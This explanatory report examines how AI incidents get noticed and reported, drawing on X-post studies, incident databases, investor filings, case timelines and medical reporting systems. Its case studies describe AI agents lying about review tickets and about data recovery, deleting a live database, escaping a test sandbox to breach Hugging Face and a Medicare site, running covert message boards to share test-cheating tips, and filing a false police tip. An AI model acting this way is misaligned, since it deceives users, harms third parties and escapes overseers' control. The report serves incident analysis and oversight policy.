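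Some users report problems to the chatbot itself, which can be worse than not reporting them at all. One user suggested edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, and over several months the company's chatbot, Grok, told the user that the edits were in a review queue. It gave ticket numbers and deadlines and claimed to have passed matters to human teams. When the user challenged it, Grok admitted that it had no such queue or access to such teams. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) found the case because somebody had posted about it publicly, and included it in *Scheming in the wild*.

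### Searching public posts for misbehaving agents

Shaffer Shane and his co-authors at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for real cases of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal that its developer or user doesn't share. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as a single action against the user's wishes, so many of their cases involve disobedience without secrecy.

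The team searched the social network X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. After merging duplicates, the team counted 698 separate incidents in the 895 posts that scored 5 or more.

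Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the minimum score of 5, which means the evidence was only partial, the behaviour was minor or the post's credibility was in some doubt. One incident scored 8. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package, and the volunteer who maintains it rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. The volunteer, an affected third party, documented the incident himself. The agent's owner later published its instructions, which contained no request for anything like this.

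The team checked the scoring on 52 posts that two human reviewers had also scored. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often two raters agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of posts and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.7. In the version that Shaffer Shane and colleagues used, larger disagreements count more heavily. The two reviewers' kappa was 0.70, and the model's agreement with their joint scores was slightly higher at 0.77.

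That is good agreement, but 52 posts are too few to test the count of 895. If the model wrongly gave a qualifying score to 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 cases would be false. The 52 posts also aren't a random sample of what the model read, because the team selected them to include both clear examples and irrelevant ones.

The posts may also be misleading. A link to a conversation on the chatbot's website is hard to fake, but a screenshot is easy to alter, and a user may leave out the instruction that caused the behaviour. The team told the model to give lower scores to jokes, advertisements and what were probably ordinary errors. It also looked into the background of some cases, but did not routinely contact the people who had posted them. The collection is therefore good evidence that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories, but a poor measure of how often it occurs.

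The monthly count of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening increased only 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction 1.3-fold. More talk about AI therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole rise. But companies released several new agents during those months, and more people may have been using agents for longer tasks. Researchers would need the total number of agent sessions, which only developers have, to separate worse behaviour from wider use.

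The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the same project recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. June's figure was therefore probably well below the 319 of February and March, so the count has fallen as well as risen, unless the method has changed. The project, now called the Loss of Control Observatory, has recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye (2026). Software developers posted most of them.

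This is a reporting channel of a kind, and nobody needs the AI company's permission to use it. But it works best for people who know what an agent should have done, have an account on X and are free to publish their work. A nurse can't post a patient's record, for example, and a parent who doesn't realise that the dose was wrong won't know there is anything to report.

### Databases that start from the news

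The public databases of AI incidents include different cases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected from X. Anyone can submit a published report to that database, usually a news article, and its editors group reports about the same event. The database includes alleged harms and near harms. The AIAAIC Repository is similar but also covers controversies. The OECD's monitor gathers news reports and groups them into incidents and hazards.

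What counts as one incident varies a good deal. The OECD monitor's entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers press reports on a study of nearly 700 cases from X, so anyone adding up entries would count all of those cases as one incident.

An event gets into these databases only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and tells a journalist who finds it interesting, and the database then picks up the story. Suppose 1,000 people receive slightly harmful medical advice from AI, and each case has a one in 1,000 chance of being recorded. Suppose also that ten chatbots insult celebrities, and each of those cases has a 50% chance. The database will contain about one case of bad advice and five insults, although the bad advice was 100 times as common. If journalists become twice as interested in AI, the number of entries may double without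 any change in the systems.

These numbers are invented, but Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) describe the same kinds of bias in *From Incidents to Insights*, a study of the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. They warn that news reports favour surprising or controversial events, that nearly all submissions are in English and that a handful of people contributed hundreds of reports each. Seven incidents involve ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire, and the researchers suspect this partly reflects the interests of a small team of editors.

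In this skewed sample, 39% of incidents harmed members of the public and 35% harmed users, and some harmed both. Richards and colleagues define "the public" as people harmed during ordinary activities they can't avoid, such as walking down the street or crossing a border. These people generally have no account with the AI company and no feedback button. The percentages can't be applied to AI harms in general, but they show that a system relying on user reports would miss many people whose cases were serious enough to make the news.

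Richards and colleagues also examined how companies responded to incidents. Since 2023, the database's editors have tried to mark reports that contain an official response from the developer or deployer. They had marked 163 reports about 48 incidents, but only five (3%) met the database's own definition by containing an official response that the company had made on its own initiative. Many of the others described how victims, schools or lawmakers had reacted. Some quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist, often to blame somebody else. For example, when a hospital's sepsis prediction system made far more errors than its developer had advertised, the developer noted that customers could adapt the system to their own practice.

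The five official responses included a Microsoft blog post after its chatbot Tay began producing racist messages in 2016, and a Google statement about historically inaccurate images from Gemini. According to Richards and colleagues, the companies expressed an intention to learn but said nothing specific about what they would do differently. The researchers also found tentative signs that organisations receive more substantial responses than individuals do. Companies may well have responded to other incidents without any editor seeing it, so five is not a count of all official responses to AI harms.

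Incident databases compiled from press reports disproportionately contain incidents that outsiders noticed. If a developer finds a fault in its own logs and corrects it quietly, there may be no news report and so no entry. These databases are therefore evidence that users, victims and journalists find harms, but not that developers find few.

### What companies told their investors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must describe their main risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. These are the risks a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?*, a November preprint by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), compared these filings with the incidents in all three databases.

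The researchers found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor. Only 2,230 involved a system developed or deployed by a company registered with the SEC. Of these, 1,901 had the two filings the researchers needed, one from before the incident and one from after it. Deliberate misuse, such as deepfake scams by unidentified criminals, made up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of those 1,901.

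Claude Opus 5.5 assigned each incident to one of 24 types of risk and did the same for passages about AI in the filings. A smaller model repeated the coding for a sample. A human coder checked 100 incidents and 100 passages, with kappas of 0.92 and 0.89. Coders then examined 94 matches between an incident and a filing, and in 89 of them the passage described the harm that had occurred. This check was more thorough than the one on the X posts, though the humans still saw only a small part of the material.

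For 950 of the 1,901 incidents (50%), the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed to investors. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings contained no matching risk. Overall, filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

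The 50% figure depends on how finely one divides the risks. The undisclosed share falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as disclosure. Using the original 24 types, it fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Even where there is a match, the company may have admitted nothing and only warned that chatbots in general can produce harmful answers.

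The company itself reported the incident in a securities filing in 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). Companies may have disclosed more incidents in other ways, such as by reporting a crash to a road safety regulator, notifying customers or publishing an explanation on their website. Allmendinger and colleagues mention a recall notice that the self-driving car company Cruise sent to a regulator, and chatbot safety changes that Snap announced on its website. One harmful answer would also rarely matter enough to investors in a company as large as Alphabet to belong in a filing.

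The way incidents were selected makes the 1.7% even harder to interpret. Most faults that companies quietly corrected are again missing. The comparison also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because they weren't registered with the SEC, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Five companies account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents.

The study does find that companies had more often disclosed the type of risk in their filings before an incident when they had supplied the AI system (58% of incidents) than when they had only deployed somebody else's (24%). Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss problems specific to AI, such as a developer changing a model without telling the deployer.

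## Incidents of 2025 and 2026: who noticed, who reported and how long it took

For a handful of recent incidents, companies, victims and governments have published enough dates to work out who noticed the behaviour, who traced it to an AI system, whom they told and how long each step took. Counts of incidents don't show these details. Some of the systems were products in public use, and others were agents in developers' own tests, where there was no customer to complain.

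### Products in public use

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks. The automated evaluations mostly looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

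User ratings probably misled OpenAI twice. The company had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. It then judged the trial partly by the same kind of click, on which a model trained to win approval will tend to score well. OpenAI thinks the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

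Users complained about the update once it was public. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and received affirmations that celebrated hunger. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and recognised the problem by Sunday, 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's account of the incident doesn't distinguish the effect of the complaints from that of its own monitoring.

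Written complaints seem to have helped reveal a fault that the ratings had hidden. A person may enjoy a chatbot's agreement but be alarmed by a screenshot of it agreeing with somebody else. Users found it harder than necessary to trace the fault to the update, because OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the change and its release notes gave too little detail about it. No general AI law required OpenAI to report the fault, since the EU's rules for general-purpose models didn't apply until that August.

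In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a well-known software investor, who had told it to change nothing. Lemkin discovered the damage himself, and the agent wrongly told him that he couldn't get the data back. He described the incident on X, and within days Replit's chief executive apologised there and promised to separate test data from live data. A customer with fewer followers might have waited longer for an answer.

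A year later, many users reportedly suffered similar damage. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted files and whole databases without its users' consent. OpenAI had already warned of potential risks. Users can recognise missing files more easily than bad advice, because they know what should be there.

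Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, harmed people who often weren't using it. Around the start of January 2026, users of X asked it to turn photographs of real women, and of some children, into sexualised images. Detecting the images and attributing them to Grok took no special skill, because Grok posted them publicly under its own name. Journalists, politicians and the women pictured complained. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation under existing online safety law, and X restricted the feature by the middle of the month. As the developer, xAI could have known before anyone else, because both the requests and the images passed through its systems.

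### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using tasks so hard that some may have had no known solution. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but agents got out and, from 11 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were looking for ways to pass the test, and nobody had instructed them to escape or break in.

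Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by the language model it uses to sort its security alerts. The company fixed the weakness, told the police and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that autonomous agents were responsible, but it didn't know which model they ran on or whose they were. An affected organisation can evidently have an excellent record of what happened on its own computers and still not know which developer to contact.

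Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with other AI companies' commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to a model with public weights that it could run itself.

OpenAI linked unusual activity in its own systems to the Hugging Face incident four days after Hugging Face announced it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert about the activity started an investigation on 19 July, and investigators found the link the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face's announcement presumably made the link easier to find.

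On 12 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run left a note for other agents in a shared software store, which later became an unauthorised message board. An internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. In early July, heavy agent traffic crashed the store. Security staff opened an incident, repaired the damage and let testing resume. The information had not reached the people who could stop the tests, and the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. Within days the agents had built another message board.

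The company also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it used this on many training runs and not on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This may overstate how well the monitor would have worked at the time, because the company has since improved it using what it learned from the incident. Still, even a much weaker monitor would have had some chance of catching agents that wrote openly about attacking a third party.

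OpenAI has since made such monitoring compulsory for training and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These rules address what went wrong in May and July more directly than another monitor would.

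### Which reporting rules covered the breach

California officials said the breach didn't meet the reporting threshold in the state's SB 53, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI.

The statute's wording makes this result understandable. Nobody was hurt, so the breach didn't count as loss of control, and the damage was far below the catastrophic level. The closest category is a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but officials could reasonably doubt that they did so by deception, or that the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI therefore had no obligation to tell the state that its agents had broken into another company's servers.

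OpenAI notified EU authorities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and Herbosch also considers this incident reportable under the AI Act itself. GovAI complains that the European rules don't require an independent investigation or oblige a developer to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. OpenAI voluntarily published a technical report and let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its models' behaviour.

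The federal practices of October 2026 are voluntary, but they would fit the breach much better. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that the practices' definition of a control incident applies whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. By that definition, some of what happened inside OpenAI in May and June might have counted as a control incident before any agent reached Hugging Face.

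### The wiki that outsiders found

OpenAI had decided not to make another incident public. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a German software developers' wiki that had been almost inactive for a decade and used it as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that they exchanged tips there on how to cheat in OpenAI's tests. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 of the agents' posts. They reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day.

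OpenAI said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after third parties made them public.

OpenAI also argued that the AI industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that developers didn't intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that OpenAI had signed the EU code, which sets reporting deadlines. The objection is only partly fair, because those deadlines are for serious incidents, and cheating tips on an abandoned wiki probably don't qualify. OpenAI was right that there was no settled rule for lesser misbehaviour,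 but it could have published the case anyway. The wiki belonged to someone else, and its owner might also have wanted to be told.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site belongs to Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, had just failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reconstructed what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

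Nobody in Australia noticed. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed the records of billions of past agent runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the event. (Some accounts say 84 days, because it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in.)

The email arrived at 2.42am on Thursday, 10 September, in an inbox for security reports from the public. Staff first read it almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon. They began checking the claim on Monday, confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, 15 September, and took the site offline that evening, more than five days after the email arrived. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

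Some of this delay was reasonable. An unexpected email about a security flaw in a government website may be a hoax, and OpenAI had said it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records. The agency rated the impact as low. But the agency evidently had no plan for whom to tell about a break-in by an AI agent. When a ministerial adviser asked whether it had involved the AI Safety Institute, its security chief said it had not, because it had first focused on verifying and containing the problem. He also intended to seek OpenAI's agreement that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent, which might have delayed public disclosure further.

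Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary hearing that the company had stayed silent for a month because it wanted "to understand more of the facts" before contacting those affected, Information Age reports. He admitted that OpenAI should have informed them much sooner, and said it had learned to do so even with partial information. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. Jo Briskey, the member of parliament who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

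Waiting for more facts was a poor reason to delay notice in this case, because Services Australia needed very few facts to act. The site stayed online for 34 days after 12 August with a weakness that OpenAI had already documented. A two-line email in August, naming the site and the date, would have let the agency fix the weakness and search its logs while OpenAI continued its investigation. Some early notices will be false alarms, but a false alarm here would have taken the agency only a few days to check.

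Australia had no general requirement to report such incidents caused by AI agents. Its government is considering one for AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome it.

### A false police tip and twenty visa forms

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It posed as a possible witness and claimed to remember somebody near the scene. The model was doing an automated test in which it invented example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out.

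Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, stopped the process responsible and told the police on 7 October. The police then found the tip in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam, so no investigator had seen it. In its public report two days later, Anthropic said that this and the other incidents it had found "had minimal real-world impact". That seems true of the tip, but only because the website's spam filter caught it.

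It is unclear whether the agent broke a rule. According to Anthropic's account, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred it from logging in or opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but left it free to submit forms. Software that searched only for breaches of the written instructions could have missed the tip. A detective would have seen the problem at once, but only if she had received the tip and known that no human wrote it.

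In another case Anthropic disclosed that October, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. According to Hoefer, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Here the model did leave the area its operator had set for it, so Hoefer thinks the case looks much like a control incident. The public learned of the first applications about five months after the model filed them.

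Anthropic told each agency involved and briefed the White House, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*. No statute appears to have required it to do so.

### Detection and notification delays compared

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. That phrase combines two delays, and the dates show that their lengths can differ greatly. Detection delay here is the time from the event until the developer found out that its own system was responsible, and notification delay is the time from then until the developer told those affected.

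| Case | Event | Developer found out | Developer told those affected | Detection delay | Notification delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April | By 2 May | 2–3 days | 5 days at most |
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 54 days at most | 29 days at least |
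| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |

Detection was fastest in the two cases where someone outside the developer had noticed something. In the Medicare portal and police tip cases, nobody outside knew that anything had happened, and the developer took weeks to find it. Four cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a developer can learn from a public complaint that something happened, roughly when and often where.

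Reporting deadlines would have been of limited help, because most start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The same limit would have made no difference to the police tip, which Anthropic reported nine days after finding it. If Anthropic had searched its test records once a week and recognised the tip in the first search, the police would have heard within about 16 days instead of 81.

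### Searching old logs

Such searches are expensive and easy to get wrong. OpenAI told the Australian committee that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving misaligned agents. Its models were reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on about 7,000 specialised processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Only OpenAI had the records, so neither Services Australia nor an outside researcher could have done this work.

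Anthropic began a similar review after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. Nine days later, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, but SecurityWeek reports that it missed a separate batch, which Anthropic came across in August while compiling material for METR's independent investigation of the incidents. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which had gone undiscovered for about seven months. The outside investigation helped before METR had found anything itself, because Anthropic had to gather its records for METR.

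The failure to look may also have happened because no one had decided whose job it was. Anthropic shared these tests with Irregular, an outside security company, and each could easily have assumed that the other was watching. In a letter, the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone at either company had seen anything unusual in the test environments before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". According to the letter, Anthropic had not answered the first question when lawmakers asked it earlier that August.

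These reviews resemble the worked example in which a developer learned from one user's report to search for the syrup error. Hugging Face's alarm and OpenAI's own alert led to an explanation of a single breach, which gave both OpenAI and Anthropic an idea of what to look for in millions of other records. This dependence on a known incident is also a weakness, because a search designed to find break-ins may miss a polite, well-formed but entirely false message to the police.

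### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, less than two weeks after the wiki story. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* recounts that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been irregular. It had often waited to combine several cases in one report, or had put them in the documentation for a new model. It now intends to publish even before it has fully corrected the behaviour.

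Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible case of misalignment. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further investigation within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases go on a slower track, which has no fixed timetable and may include notifying third parties.

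OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore sets its firmest targets for cases that affect nobody outside the company, and none for cases where a victim may be waiting to hear. Complex investigations take longer, but a company can tell a victim what it knows long before it is ready to publish a full explanation, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face case a day after making the connection. Notifying victims and publishing explanations need separate deadlines, but the framework as described sets targets only for publication.

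Australian officials ran into this gap within days. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach on 10 September. Eight days later, one of the minister's staff emailed the agency about the six- and 12-day targets and wondered whether the breach fitted either category. The government still didn't know when the public would hear about it.

The six cases that OpenAI released with the framework show how slow the old practice was. Among other things, models had hidden mistakes from users, used an exposed access key without permission, and uploaded files to the internet to cite them as sources. Going by the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI published the most recent case 38 days after discovering it, another after 69 days, and at least three after 114 days. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one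 of the file uploads to October 2025, so nearly a year passed before anyone outside the company could learn from it.

If OpenAI keeps to its new targets, other developers will hear of such faults much sooner. But OpenAI still decides what counts, and its employees do the flagging, so a customer who finds a fault has to persuade one of them first. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

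It also has reasons to be cautious about what it publishes. A candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. After the Hugging Face disclosures, a nonprofit sued OpenAI, which calls the case "completely without merit". Arlen described the same incentive problem for companies whose employees commit crimes, though none of the AI companies has given fear of lawsuits as its reason for a delay. After the wiki story, OpenAI specifically denied that its lawyers had pressured employees.

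### From selected cases to other systems

These cases became public because OpenAI and Anthropic searched their records and published some of what they found. A developer that never searched would have nothing to disclose and might look safer by comparison. The Indian Express mentions that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported misalignment incidents months after the fact, but readers cannot tell from this whether their systems misbehave less than OpenAI's or their staff have looked less.

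Self-disclosure also skews the evidence about who notices incidents. If the known cases come mainly from developers' own log searches, developers will appear to detect most harm. The wiki posts, which OpenAI knew about and left out of its reports, became public only because outsiders looked. Nobody can count the incidents that developers and outsiders both missed. OpenAI warns that its six reports are individual instances and don't show how often misalignment occurs.

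The dates are more trustworthy when someone outside the company responsible has confirmed them. Hugging Face published its own account before OpenAI did, and the Australian emails show when the notice arrived and what officials did with it. The discovery dates, such as 28 September in the police case, mostly come from the company alone. A company that wanted to appear prompt could date discovery from the end of its investigation instead of from when an employee first saw something odd. Dating OpenAI's detection of the wider problem from late May, when its own team saw agents getting onto the internet, would make the Hugging Face breach look like a failure to act on a known fault.

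Rates of misbehaviour in these tests shouldn't be applied to products, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without many of the safeguards that customers' agents have. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. But a product that carries out 100 times as many tasks could still produce as many incidents as the tests did.

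The communication failures apply more readily to other settings. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden behaviour in May, but the right people didn't hear of it. The same could happen at a clinic where a receptionist takes three calls about odd dosing advice. Services Australia had a mailbox for security tips but no agreed route from there to the people responsible for AI. A hospital that depends on a developer's model could prepare for a notice from the developer by naming one person to receive it and giving that person the authority to switch the system off. The developer could keep an up-to-date contact for each business customer, which it can't do for every website an agent might access.

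Log searches carry over less well to customers' conversations, which are far more private than test records. Also, in all the test cases, the harmful act was a command or a submitted form that the developer had on record. Even a $500,000-a-day search could miss the mother's conversation about fever syrup unless somebody had first reported what was on the label.

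## Reporting systems in medicine, transport and software security

Hospitals have little experience reporting AI faults, but they have reported drug side effects and equipment failures for decades. Aviation, car manufacturing and software also have reporting systems, and different people are responsible for reporting in each.

### Medicines: voluntary reports from doctors and patients

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors, pharmacists and patients choose to make when they suspect the drug caused a reaction. To measure how many reactions go unreported, researchers search intensively for reactions in a hospital or general practice and then check how many reached the reporting system.

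Hazell and Shakir, in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), combined 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median rate of under-reporting was 94%, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often, but in the 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median rate of under-reporting was still 85%. Even harm that nobody could overlook can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels off. Only 4% of 674 cases were reported to the national programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff had reported about 72% of severe skin reactions, so low rates aren't inevitable.

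The 94% figure includes reactions that doctors never connected with the drug and reactions that they connected with it but didn't report. The figure can't be applied directly to AI, but it shows how little a voluntary system may collect, even from trained people who see the patient.

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviews 65 studies. Ignorance was a reason for underreporting in 56 of them, and an average of 38% of respondents in those studies cited it. It included failing to recognise a reaction, not knowing how to report it and believing that only serious reactions need reporting. Lethargy, such as lack of time or forgetting, was a reason in 55 studies, and an average of 33% of their respondents cited it. Only six studies mentioned a lack of feedback on earlier reports, but an average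 of 29% of their respondents cited it, so researchers may have asked about it too rarely. In 12 studies, some professionals thought that reporting wasn't their responsibility, which is another example of the problem of many hands. Lectures and workshops increase reporting, but the effect fades.

Much less is known about patients. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 studies. Many patients didn't know they could report, some assumed their doctor would do it, and better-educated people were more likely to report. Patients describe symptoms and their effect on daily life in more detail than professionals do, but they supplied only 9% of reports in 2014. None of the 13 studies described the people who declined to take part. People who ignore surveys probably ignore reporting forms too, so the studies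 may have missed the most typical non-reporters.

A patient with a rash can find the drug's name on the box or in the pharmacy's records. The mother with the fever syrup, however, would more readily suspect the syrup than the chatbot. If a doctor reported the child's overdose as a drug problem, the report would probably name the syrup but not the source of the dose. Reports about a drug also accumulate over the years because its chemistry stays the same, whereas a developer may replace a model before a second family complains.

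### Medical devices: legal duties for manufacturers and hospitals

American law relies less on goodwill when the product is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices, sets out the division of work in FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the event needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health |
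| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunctions of the same kind | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Patients and individual professionals may report but don't have to, as *Materiovigilance in Perspective* explains. Doctors' offices don't count as facilities, so a small clinic may have no duty to report either.

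The rules treat near misses unevenly. A manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction that hurt nobody, but the hospital where it happened need not tell anyone, and the manufacturer often has no other way to find out. Hospital staff can't be relied on to volunteer the information. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* estimates that about 45% of health professionals have come across harm or problems involving a device and about 17% have ever reported any. (The two figures come from overlapping but different sets of surveys, with widely varying results.)

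Device manufacturers must assess every complaint to decide whether it describes a reportable event, and a complaint can be any written, electronic or spoken claim that a device is deficient. This rule is less well known but may be more useful for AI. If chatbot developers had the same duty, they would have to assess each comment alleging that a chatbot gave a wrong dose.

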